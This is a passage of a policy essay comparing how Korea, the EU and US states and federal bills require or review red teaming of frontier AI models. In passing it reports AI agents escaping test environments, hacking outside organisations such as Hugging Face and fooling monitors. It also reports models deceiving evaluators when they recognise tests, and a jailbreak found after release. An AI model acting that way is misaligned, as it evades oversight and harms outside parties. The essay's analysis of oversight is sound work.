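The example scoring system shows how poorly the method fits such risks. A team gives each risk one to three points for impact and one to three for how feasible the attack is, then adds them. The top impact score covers a complete shutdown of the system or a direct leak of confidential information, and help with a pathogen could score no higher. If extracting that help took advanced expertise, feasibility would score one and the total would be four, a "medium" risk that the company could leave until it next replaced the system. The institute presents the scale only as an example and lets companies use their own,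 but a frontier developer would need a different one.

The sample has a related weakness. Its chatbot is allowed to explain hacking, since the staff work in security, but should not give out information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None of the 21 attack scenarios mentions these weapons. This is a good argument for having a reviewer, who would have spotted the gap before the exercise began by comparing the requirement with the test plan.

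### Who uses it

There is little evidence that companies use the guide, and the institute's web page for it does not name any that do. Outside the institute, *Executive Summary / 경영진 요약*, an unofficial draft guideline on red teaming in Korean and English, drew on the Japanese guidance. Its February 2026 version added a framework for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, apparently to cover a subject that the Japanese guide mostly omits. Companies may be using the guide privately, since they have no reason to announce it and the institute tells them to protect their reports.

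The guide could still influence suppliers through their customers. The institute suggests that businesses consult it when they buy AI systems. A bank choosing a chatbot, for example, could ask the supplier for the red team's report, which would give the supplier a commercial reason to do red teaming even without a law requiring it.

### South Korea's duty

The South Korean parliament passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Its main safety duties, in Article 32, apply to AI systems trained with more computation than a limit the government sets by decree. The limit is 10^26 operations, the same as in Biden's order. The decree adds conditions about how advanced the technology is and how seriously the system could affect people's lives and rights. Officials said around the time the act took effect that no Korean model yet met the conditions.

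A company with such a system must identify, assess and reduce the system's risks throughout its life. It must also have a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and must send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. Other articles set duties for "high-impact" AI in fields such as healthcare and hiring, but those duties depend on how a company uses a system, not on how powerful the model is.

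Article 32 doesn't mention red teaming, unlike the European Union's AI Act, which names adversarial testing, so a Korean developer could argue that it had assessed a risk by running a benchmark. The minister can specify in a notice how companies should carry out the duties, which means the ministry could ask for red teaming without a new law. The duty's effect therefore depends heavily on how detailed the ministry's instructions are and how closely officials read what companies send.

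Unlike the American reporting scheme, the act lets officials order a company to correct a violation. The ministry could do this if, for example, a company had five generalists test a huge model for an afternoon and the ministry concluded that this did not amount to assessing the risk. Officials would need to know what an adequate exercise looks like, and the obvious place to find out is the Korean AI safety institute, which opened in November 2024 within ETRI, a government-funded research institute for electronics and telecommunications. Under the act, the institute studies risks, develops evaluation methods and helps companies meet their Article 32 duties. It can't order a test or fine anyone, because enforcement belongs to the ministry.

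The company in the Japanese example would probably have no duties under Article 32, because it did not train a model anywhere near the limit. The Korean duty is aimed at frontier developers, for whom the Japanese guide is least useful. A Korean official looking for an existing method to judge those developers' red teams would do better to start with the American draft or the British safeguard principles.

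The penalties are weak. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, which is trivial for a company that can afford to train such a model. A company can be fined for a poor risk assessment only if it disobeys an order to correct it. The ministry also announced a grace period of at least a year, so under that plan it would impose no fines before January 2027.

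## European Union: adversarial testing required by law

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing. South Korea's parliament, by contrast, let a ministry decide whether developers must red team. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office, part of the European Commission (the EU's executive), has been able to demand those documents from developers in the EU's case, test a model itself and penalise the developer. Developers do not need official approval for a red team plan in advance. By early December, the Commission had not fined anyone under Article 55.

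### Which models, and which duties

The duty in Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", meaning companies that develop such models and offer them in the EU, wherever they are based. A systemic risk must come from the model's high-impact capabilities, affect the EU market significantly, and be able to spread at scale through products that other companies build on the model. The effect on the market can result from the model's reach or from actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society.

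For most companies, the amount of computation used in training matters more than this definition. The law presumes systemic risk if training a model took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order and the Korean decree. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk after a warning from its Scientific Panel of independent experts. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, mentions the number of parameters, dataset size and number of registered users as relevant facts in *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

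Article 55 gives these providers four duties. They must evaluate the model using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", which includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing" to find and reduce systemic risks. They must assess and reduce such risks from the model's development, sale or use. They must also report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and keep the model secure. These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year.

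A provider therefore has to keep a record that others can examine. But the article leaves most of the red team design open. It sets no minimum number of hours, lists no threats and doesn't mention outside testers. A company that had five generalists test a model for one afternoon would literally comply if it documented what happened. To object, the AI Office would have to argue that an afternoon of testing does not reflect the state of the art.

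### What the Code of Practice adds

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, makes that argument easier. Independent experts appointed by the European Commission led the drafting of its *Safety & Security Chapter*, which covers systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, but according to *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), signatories will often have to use at least state-of-the-art methods unless they can show that a less advanced method conclusively rules out the risk.

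One of the Code's appendices covers elicitation, the work of getting a model to show everything it can do. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), evaluators have to match the abilities of the people who might misuse the model. If a criminal group could connect the model to laboratory software, let it reason for longer and train it further on the group's own data, a tester who only types questions into a chat window will underestimate the danger. Signatories also have to minimise the chance that the model deceives its evaluators. Nobody yet knows how to do this reliably when a model recognises that it is being tested, as Apollo Research found Claude did.

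The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the Code's rules on external testing. Signatories must have qualified, independent external evaluators assess their models for systemic risk. The evaluators must have relevant technical expertise and follow strict security rules. They get adequate access, which can include the model's internal calculations, the reasoning it writes before it answers, and the version with the fewest safeguards.

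A company can skip the external evaluators in two cases. Either its model is comparably safe to one already proved safe, or it can't find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. The first exception makes sense for a minor update, although even a minor update can weaken a safeguard. The second is easier to abuse. A company may well fail to find a good evaluator if it offers a low fee, a week's notice and a contract that forbids publication. The AI Office would have to examine the company's offers as well as the refusals to decide whether its efforts were reasonable.

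The Code also does not explain exactly what "adequate" and "appropriate" access mean in practice. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, offers some guidance in a sample safety framework that is based on the Code and free for any company to copy. The framework has separate sections on the qualifications of evaluation teams, their resources and the use of independent outside assessors.

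Signatories send the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report before they release a model. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* says the report covers the risks they identified, their analysis, the measures they took and the external evaluations, and that they must update it as the risks change. Officials can read about a red team exercise before the public gets the model, but the company doesn't have to wait for their verdict, so a careful reading may come too late to affect the release.

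### Signatories and holdouts

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code, as Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, the one relevant to red teaming, and Meta did not sign.

The Act lets providers rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, but reserves the formal "presumption of conformity", under which regulators assume a company complies with the Act, for companies that follow a European harmonised standard. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, goes slightly further and says that companies that sign and follow the Code get this presumption too. In practice, a signatory mostly has to show that it kept its promises and does not have to defend every choice of method from scratch.

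Meta has the same duties under Article 55 but must show that it meets them by other adequate means. For example, it could submit its own red teaming method and argue that the method finds dangerous capabilities at least as reliably as testing under the Code. The AI Office would probably judge the method against the Code anyway, since the Code is the most detailed official account of good practice.

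The hardest case would be a non-signatory with a large, skilled internal red team and no outside testers. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told journalists in November that the AI Act obliges companies with very capable models to use external experts, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Code includes this requirement but Article 55 does not, so the Commission has to derive it from the general duty to assess and reduce systemic risks. That reading is reasonable because a company has an interest in its own model passing. But a non-signatory could contest it in court, and no judge has yet ruled on it.

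### Reading the plan and testing the model

The AI Office has two main ways to find out whether a red team exercise was any good, and they answer different questions.

Article 91 lets the AI Office demand documents and information from a provider. The Office can use this power to review the design of a red team exercise, but only after the company has chosen it. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information the Office wants, set a deadline and warn of possible fines. Officials can learn from the answers, without access to the model, whether an exercise could have found the danger it was meant to find. For example, they can see that a team without biologists was a poor choice for testing a biological threat.

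Article 92 lets the Office evaluate the model itself, for instance when the documents are insufficient. This can reveal a weakness that a thorough red team missed, or show that a model is fairly safe even though its developer barely tested it. The rules for such tests have applied since 10 August 2026. Under the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), officials can ask for access to a model's source code, its weights and the computers that run it. They can ask for every level of access that the company gives its own staff, and more if the evaluation needs it. The company may not impose restrictions that seriously hamper the work. The Commission can also require the company to switch off logs of the testers' activity, so that it can't watch the attacks and prepare for them.

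AISI gets some of this access from companies that want to work with it. The Commission can order it from a company that doesn't.

The Commission can also appoint independent experts to run the tests. It can choose them from a standing list or appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly. It must consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or money with a provider, and whether they have had a contract with one in at least the previous 12 months. This could exclude many of the best candidates, because the people who know most about red teaming frontier models have often worked for the companies that make them. The provider can object to an expert if it gives reasons.

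The two powers lead to the same sanctions. Under Article 93, the Commission can require corrective measures, and in serious cases it can restrict a model's availability in the EU. If there is an urgent risk of serious harm, it can keep a model off the market based on a provisional finding, before it opens formal proceedings. Article 101 allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

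The Commission has no general power to veto a red team plan before the exercise begins, whereas the EU's financial authorities check a bank's plan beforehand. In terms of the seven degrees of obligation, Article 55 imposes a duty to test, with review on request, and the Commission can later bar sales.

### A thin red team report

Suppose a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion has signed the Code and sends the AI Office a Model Report shortly before a release. The report's section on biological weapons describes one exercise, in which two outside biologists each spent ten hours testing the public version of the chatbot and elicited nothing dangerous.

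An official who knows the subject would quickly notice that twenty hours is little time compared with the more than 150 that experts spent on Claude, and that testers who used only the public version can't have learned what the model would reveal without its filters. The official could ask who the biologists were, what they tried, which attacker they were supposed to imitate, and whether anyone had tested a version without safeguards. A letter asking these questions might be enough to get the company to run a better exercise, which is the Office's aim.

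The company might instead exaggerate by claiming that the biologists had also tested the unprotected model. It could be fined for misleading the Office even if the model was harmless. An employee who knew the truth could report the false claim anonymously through a secure inbox, which Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes. A business that had built a product on the model could also complain to the Commission, although it would be less likely to know how the model was tested.

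If the company answered truthfully but refused to do more, the Commission could treat the weak exercise as a breach of Article 55 and require the company to correct it. The company might then offer to repeat the exercise with more time and an unprotected version of the model. The Commission could make this offer legally binding and reopen the case if the company broke it.

The Office could also order the company to provide a version of the model without refusals, and appoint virologists with no recent contract with the company to test it. If they obtained a workable protocol for a pathogen, the Commission could demand stronger safeguards or restrict sales, even before finishing its investigation if the danger was urgent. If the virologists also failed, there would be little reason to restrict the model. The company would still have broken the law by testing it badly, but a fine would probably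 be smaller because the Commission has to consider the gravity of the breach.

The maximum fine would be €600 million. The €15 million figure applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million. The Commission would first have to send the company its preliminary findings, give it at least 21 days to reply, and let it see the file on request. The Commission has five years from the breach to impose a fine.

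The company could keep selling the model in the meantime, unless the Commission ordered otherwise. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year, and that having to stop using a system until its compliance is proven could hurt more than a one-off penalty.

The company could claim in its defence that its model was comparably safe to an older one, or that no qualified evaluator had been available. It could also dispute that 20 hours fell below the state of the art, and both sides would then bring in experts. The Code's requirement that testers match the likely attacker would help the Commission on this last point, because the company would have to argue that nobody would spend more than 20 hours trying to make a biological weapon.

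### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, but Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives 24 August. His date seems more likely, since he is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, and 29 August was a Saturday. He reports that each was titled "Simple request for information". The Office can send some AI companies a "simple" request they may legally ignore, but Mondaq describes requests to providers of general-purpose models as binding.

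One set of requests concerned copyright and training data, and the other covered security, external evaluations, and how companies monitor their models once they are on the market. Virkkunen said that the security questions had gone to about ten companies with the most advanced models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese firms, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. She added that the Commission had enclosed guidance on carrying out external evaluations, which need a high level of expertise and enough time. Officials thus sent companies advice on red team design together with legally binding questions about what they had done, a combination that Biden's officials had planned but never achieved.

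The Office soon turned to a more urgent matter, the summer's incidents. Yicai, a Chinese financial news outlet, reports that Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained in August that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from "a company blog post". In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office had found these insufficient. The Office's legal powers are an advantage over the agreements that AISI and CAISI depend on, because the Office can require a better answer when a voluntary one is inadequate.

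On 6 November, the Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. Virkkunen told ECO that both companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She thought the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where in the EU they had effects, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

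KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reports that the replies arrived on 24 November. Ten days later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources saying that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. By then, there was no public sign that the Commission had used its power to test a model.

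Formal proceedings would carry political risks. Donald Trump has often accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies, and he threatened a "very big price" after the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a research organisation, told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement were likely to set the tone for years. She and others wanted the Commission to use its powers early. So far it has moved at an ordinary pace for a regulator. That is slow compared with the Commerce Department, which suspended Anthropic's models in one evening, but it gives companies a chance to respond before they lose sales.

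### When the test itself causes the harm

Some lawyers argue that the AI Act doesn't cover the incidents in the case against OpenAI and Anthropic, because they happened during tests and the Act largely exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. This legal difficulty matters for any red team law.

A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission will not apply the rules during the testing phase. The official added that the rules do apply if a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. On this view, a laboratory can run a dangerous test without breaking the Act as long as the model stays in its test environment.

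The text gives the Commission some support. Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development", a word that would add little if the law did not apply before release. Bloomberg's sources similarly argue that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. But the duties apply to providers of models, and a company that tests an experimental model and never sells it could argue that it isn't the model's provider. The argument for enforcement is stronger if the company later releases the model that escaped or a closely related one.

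The dispute doesn't undermine the basic duty to red team a product. Once a company offers a model in the EU, the Office can ask how it tested that model, including in the months before release. It remains uncertain how far the Office can control the safety of the testing itself, such as whether a test machine is connected to the internet. Anthropic's breaches began with this kind of mistake, and a regulator that could act only after an escape would find the mistake too late.

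### Objections to the European approach

Companies can reasonably complain that "state of the art" is vague. A testing method may become outdated within months, and competent experts can disagree about whether 40 hours of testing is enough. A provider that could be fined 3% of its turnover would want to know in advance what the Office will accept.

Guidance that officials can revise quickly would work better than a fixed number of hours, which would be clearer but would soon be wrong and would give companies a reason to do exactly that much. The Office has begun to write such guidance. At a workshop in July 2026, it presented experts from 19 organisations with a proposal for scoring external evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* explains that evaluators should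 know the relevant field, have the skills to assess systemic risks, and be free from the provider's managerial, financial and operational influence. The experts liked the proposal but raised some concerns, and the Office says its views may change as the field develops. The Office has also sought advice on "embedded" evaluations in the European Commission's *Call for participants*.

The *Position Statement* from the think tank interface goes further, asking the Office to set up a clear accreditation scheme for evaluators, partly so that companies feel safe sharing sensitive information with them. Accreditation would also make it harder for a company to claim that it had found no suitable tester, but it would provide little information about the plan those testers followed. The guidance sent with the August requests may be more useful for this purpose. If it stays with the ten or so companies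 that received it, other developers will have to guess what it contains.

Another objection is that companies write their own thresholds, which determine what their red teams test for. Under the Code, each signatory decides how much systemic risk it will accept and describes this in its safety framework. If a company defines an unacceptable model as one that lets a complete novice make a pathogen, its red team will recruit novices, and a model that greatly helps trained biologists could pass.

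The AI Office can challenge such a threshold because Article 55 requires companies to reduce systemic risks, not just follow their own policies. The novice standard above would be hard to defend if the company's own staff believed graduate students were a likely threat. There is also a case for letting companies go first while nobody knows the right threshold, since officials can compare ten frameworks and ask the company with the weakest one to explain it. But that works only if the Office can check what companies tell it. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, The Future Society and other organisations point out that the Act's most demanding obligations rest on providers' own declarations. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about things like evaluation results, and to follow up its requests with evaluations, fines and, where necessary, removing models from the market.

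This leads to doubts about the Office's size. Pisonero Hernández reported for Agence Europe, before the enforcement powers took effect, that 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. With about ten companies under scrutiny, that is four people per company, and they also have to write guidance, read incident reports and prepare for legal challenges from firms with far more lawyers. (Britain's AISI has more technical staff but none of these powers.)

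The Office does have outside help from a Scientific Panel of 60 members and a Lead Scientific Adviser, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. A simple majority of the Panel can issue an alert that lets the Commission use its powers to request information and evaluate a model. The European Commission notes that the Panel held a special meeting on 9 October about the loss-of-control incidents. But most of its members are academics with other jobs, and they can't replace permanent staff who follow one company's tests from month to month.

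Forty people are probably enough to read ten companies' red team plans and ask good questions about them. Testing each new model from those companies in depth would take many more people, so the Office will have to choose which models to test. Because companies don't know in advance which models it will pick, they all have some reason to test theirs properly.

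## US state laws and a federal bill: disclosure, audit and review before release

In the United States, the binding rules for frontier developers come from the states. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish and follow a safety plan. New York will impose similar requirements from January 2027, and Illinois has added a requirement for an outside audit. Congress has passed nothing comparable, but a bill that reached the House in November 2026 would go further than all three states by having the National Security Agency examine models before release.

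### Publishing a plan and keeping to it

California's law, SB 53, covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 computing operations. Its stricter duties apply to "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Kodama and Chen (2026) explain in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff, that a large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" on its website. The framework describes how the company assesses catastrophic risks, works with third parties and protects its model weights. Catastrophic risks include help with biological and other unconventional weapons, autonomous cyberattacks, and models that evade their developers' control.

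California's SB 53 legally requires large developers to follow the testing plans in their public frameworks, but lets them decide what those plans say. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious the violation is.

A large developer must also publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. The report summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. The company can redact trade secrets and details that would endanger public safety. The law doesn't specify how many hours testers should get or which version of the model they should attack, so a summary can leave out the facts a reader would need to judge a red team design.

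Under SB 53, whether a company can comply by having five generalists attack a model for an afternoon depends on what its framework promised. If the framework says that "qualified staff will test each model before release", the company has a fair argument that it complied, but if it says that biologists will spend 40 hours on a version without refusals, the company has violated the law. A cautious lawyer would advise publishing the vaguer sentence, which is a bad incentive to build into a safety law. Publication offsets this incentive a little, because customers and journalists can compare frameworks and ask why one is so thin. A company that also sells in the EU has to satisfy the AI Office anyway.

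### When a true sentence misleads

SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. For large developers, the prohibition extends to statements about compliance with their own frameworks. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable in the circumstances.

If the company with the five generalists writes that "biosecurity experts" attacked the model, the statement is plainly false. "Our red team found no dangerous biological capability" is harder to judge, because every word is true but a reader would assume that somebody on the team knew biology. California could argue that the sentence misleads by omission, and the company could reply that it believed its testers were good enough. It would be safer for the company to report the bad exercise honestly, as with any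 duty to disclose.

Officials would usually need someone inside the company to tell them about a false claim. Kodama and Chen note that California protects employees who report violations of the law, and gives further protection to those whose job is to assess or manage risk. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates on the investigation to whoever reported the problem. A tester who reads a false account of her own exercise can therefore report it through this channel.

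The law normally gives a developer 15 days to tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident, such as a model deceptively subverting its developer's controls. The developer doesn't have to report this behavior if it occurs in an evaluation designed to provoke deception. Without the exemption, developers would have a reason to test less, as they had under Biden's reporting duty. But the exemption also means the state may never see the results of the most revealing tests. It is less clear whether the exemption covers an agent that fools its monitors during an ordinary hacking test, since that test wasn't designed to provoke deception.

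A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, while the EU's ceiling is 3% of turnover. Fines for several violations would add up, and a company may fear the publicity more than the fine. Still, the fine for breaking one promise about testing might be less than the cost of a good biosecurity exercise.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Kodama and Chen, it resembles SB 53 but requires more detailed frameworks and gives developers 72 hours instead of 15 days to report an incident. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The extra detail could matter more for red teaming than the larger fines, because a developer that has to describe its testing more fully can rely less on phrases like "qualified staff". But the developer still chooses which tests to run, so it could comply with a poor exercise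 described in enough detail.

### Illinois brings in an auditor

Illinois enacted SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. Mills (2026) says in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* that the act's disclosure duties begin on 1 January 2027. Annual independent audits follow in 2028. The audits address the biggest weakness of disclosure, which is that usually no one outside the company sees its tests.

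The problems an auditor can catch depend on what she has to check. If she checks only whether the company followed its framework, she would catch a red team exercise that never took place but, like an auditor under the White House accord, could pass a weak one that followed the plan. If she also has to check whether the framework and the tests were good enough, she must judge the design of the red teaming, and could give a bad report to a company that followed its plan perfectly.

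Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, in June 2026. Under the draft, private bodies would have audited companies' compliance with its transparency requirements, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill on catastrophic risk, *The FRONTIER Act*. Under this bill, licensed reviewers would assess whether a very large developer's framework, governance and risk monitoring are adequate for "achieving acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Such a reviewer could object to the five generalists even if the company had promised nothing better.

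Illinois requires companies to publish a framework as well as be audited, so the commitments in that framework are the obvious starting point for auditors. Checking whether a company has kept those commitments is easier than an audit that goes further, and companies would rather pay for the easier check. Whether Illinois's audits go further will depend on how its officials and auditors interpret the requirement in 2028.

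An annual audit is also slow. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 only 84 days after Mythos 5. At that pace, an auditor would examine the testing of four models at each visit, three of which the company would already have replaced. The auditor could still discover that the company habitually cuts its exercises short, and the threat of a bad report may improve the next exercise, but a report written in December can't stop a release from the previous February. The June draft proposed audits twice a year (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026), which would help somewhat.

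### Who checks the auditor

A developer that picks its own auditor can pick a lenient one. Two California measures of 2026 address this problem by regulating auditors. AB 1405 began as a plan for AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would publish information about them and take complaints of misconduct. A buyer could use this public register to find out who signed an audit and whether anyone had complained about that person, but would learn little about the auditor's skill. An enrolled auditor with a clean record could still fail to notice that a biological test involved no biologists.

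In its original, more ambitious form, SB 813 would have had the state designate private organisations to certify AI developers, and certified developers would have had some protection in court if their models caused harm. The state would have checked the certifiers' methods, and the certifiers would have checked the companies. The legal protection would have given developers a strong reason to take part, but also to seek a lenient certifier. If one certifier required 150 hours of expert red teaming and a competitor accepted 20, developers could favour the competitor. The state would have had to compare certifiers' standards and withdraw a designation when those standards became too weak, so it would still have needed people who understood red team design.

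The federal bills would put the federal government in charge of approving auditors. The June draft would have had CAISI certify them. The FRONTIER Act would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security to license them, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

Mehr News Agency's *تلاش آنتروپیک برای دخالت در قانونگذاری هوش مصنوعی*, citing Reuters, describes a federal bill under which companies could pay their assessors as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Assessors who found an imminent danger would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. The fee rule would stop the most blatant form of bribery, but assessors could still worry about losing future contracts.

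### The American AI Security Act

Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, announced the American AI Security Act on 18 September 2026 and introduced it on 10 November. They want the government to examine models itself. AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) describes an earlier, related Senate bill. That bill would have set up a safety review office, made developers follow red teaming standards and prohibited the release of risky models, but it lapsed.

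According to MeriTalk, the new bill would have the Commerce Department write rules for "covered" models together with the Defense Department, the NSA and other officials. Before first releasing a covered model or deploying a substantially modified version, a developer would have to give the NSA access to the model and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

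The NSA would have 30 days, which could be extended once by another 30. The developer could then generally deploy the model only if it implemented the NSA's recommendations. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model.

Suppose the company with the five generalists submits its next model. It gives an honest account of its afternoon of red teaming and provides access to the model. So far it has complied with the bill, which requires it to share information about its safety tests but not to run good ones. NSA specialists then test the model themselves, and in the first week they get it to write working code for attacking a hospital's network. They recommend a stronger filter and another round of red teaming by people who know how to attack networks. The company now has to do both before release. No state law would produce this outcome, because none requires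 an official with access to the model to review it before release.

If the NSA is short of staff and doesn't finish its review within 60 days, the company may release the model even if it has had only one afternoon of testing. This default protects developers from year-long government delays, but it also makes the standard in practice depend on how many qualified people the NSA can spare. If six companies each submitted a covered model every 12 weeks, the NSA would have 26 reviews a year and, at 30 days each, about two under way on an average day. That seems manageable for an agency of its size, but less so if several companies released models in the same two weeks, as competitors tend to do.

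Commerce's rules would also have to define when the 30 days begin. If the period began with the first email rather than a complete set of documents, a company could send its test records on day 25 and wait for the deadline to pass.

### Why the NSA, and what would be left for CAISSI

Gottheimer says that outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace a government review. An official who knows how foreign intelligence services break into power stations can judge whether a model would help them, and most private testers can't have that knowledge. The NSA already decides which models qualify for the voluntary classified test under Executive Order 14409, so the bill would build on existing work. (Gottheimer is also the senior Democrat on the House subcommittee that oversees the NSA, which may have made it the natural agency for him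 to choose.)

The NSA is a much less convincing choice for biology. A signals intelligence agency has no obvious reason to employ people who can tell a workable pathogen protocol from a bad one, so the NSA would have to borrow them. It would be sensible to ask CAISI, which, with its predecessors, has tested models for biological risks since 2024, although CAISI's small budget limits how much it could help.

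CAISSI could still have an important job under the bill. Its parent department, Commerce, would write the rules, and CAISSI could draft the parts on what developers must submit. If developers had to report their testers' expertise, hours, access and criterion of success, the NSA would receive much of what it needs for a design review. CAISSI could also keep its voluntary agreements and use them for risks that the bill leaves out, such as models that escape their developers' control without being told to.

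That omission is odd after the summer of 2026. A review of hacking skills would show whether an agent could break into a company like Hugging Face, but not how likely it was to try. Gottheimer and Lawler's separate proposal, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would have NIST develop ways to find and control AI agents. WLRN describes the results as guidelines, so developers might face a mandatory review of their models' capabilities but only voluntary guidance on their tendencies.

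Other bills would strengthen CAISI directly. Obernolte introduced the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) in the U.S. Congress to establish a federal AI evaluation centre in law, making it harder for a president to abolish. The House Science Committee advanced the bill a week later, on 25 June, according to AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). Permanent status alone would not give the centre any power over red team plans.

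### Delay, secrecy and modified models

Sixty days is a long time in this industry, more than two thirds of the interval between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1. A company that finished a model in June might have to wait until August while a foreign competitor released its own.

Gottheimer's answer, quoted in New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*, is that the bill "isn't about stopping AI or stifling innovation" but about deploying it safely. That explains his intent but not how long companies would wait. The bill's fixed 30-day deadline is a better answer. Kodama and Chen report that the EU's Code of Practice recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days with a model before release, and 30 calendar days contain about 21 business days. Companies that have signed the Code should already be planning for a delay of this length, and the two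 reviews could run at the same time. For these companies, the main added delay would come from the extension.

Having no scheduled review also causes delays. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, reports that the Commerce Department's order kept Anthropic's two models offline worldwide for 18 days in June. That was shorter than a 30-day review, but it affected customers who had already built the models into their work. A developer can plan for a 30-day review, but the bill wouldn't necessarily prevent unplanned shutdowns, since outside researchers could still find a jailbreak after release, as they did with Fable 5.

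Secrecy is a stronger objection, because a developer might learn that it had to add a filter without learning which classified test it had failed. In August, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand and four Democratic colleagues complained about secrecy under the voluntary system. Her office's *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026) objects to "opaque standards" for judging a model's risk to national security. Such standards would do more damage under a mandate, because a developer could no longer decline the test.

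Gottheimer's point about clearances explains why some of the work has to be secret, but not why all of it does. The NSA could keep its test questions classified and still publish which threats it tested, how long it spent and whether it recommended changes. Gottheimer has also stressed that intelligence agencies should keep sharing information with Congress and briefing its members. Members with clearances could usefully ask whether the NSA had enough biologists, but they would be relying on the agency's own account of its work.

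The phrase "substantial modification" could cause the most trouble in practice. Anthropic trained a new filter to block the Fable 5 jailbreak. If a new filter counted as a substantial modification, the company might have to wait 30 days to deploy it while attackers kept using the jailbreak. But a company could pass the review with a strict filter and loosen it the following week if filter changes never counted. Retraining is also a poor dividing line, because connecting an unchanged model to a web browser and a bank account can make it far more dangerous than another month of training would.

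Commerce could write a rule that lets a developer deploy a stronger safeguard immediately and tell the NSA afterwards, but requires a review before the developer weakens a safeguard, gives the model new tools or exceeds a set amount of extra training. Some cases would still be difficult. Anthropic's new filter, for example, also refused more harmless requests. A company that later relaxed such a filter to please programmers would be weakening a safeguard, perhaps only slightly, and an official would have to decide whether the change warranted another month of review.

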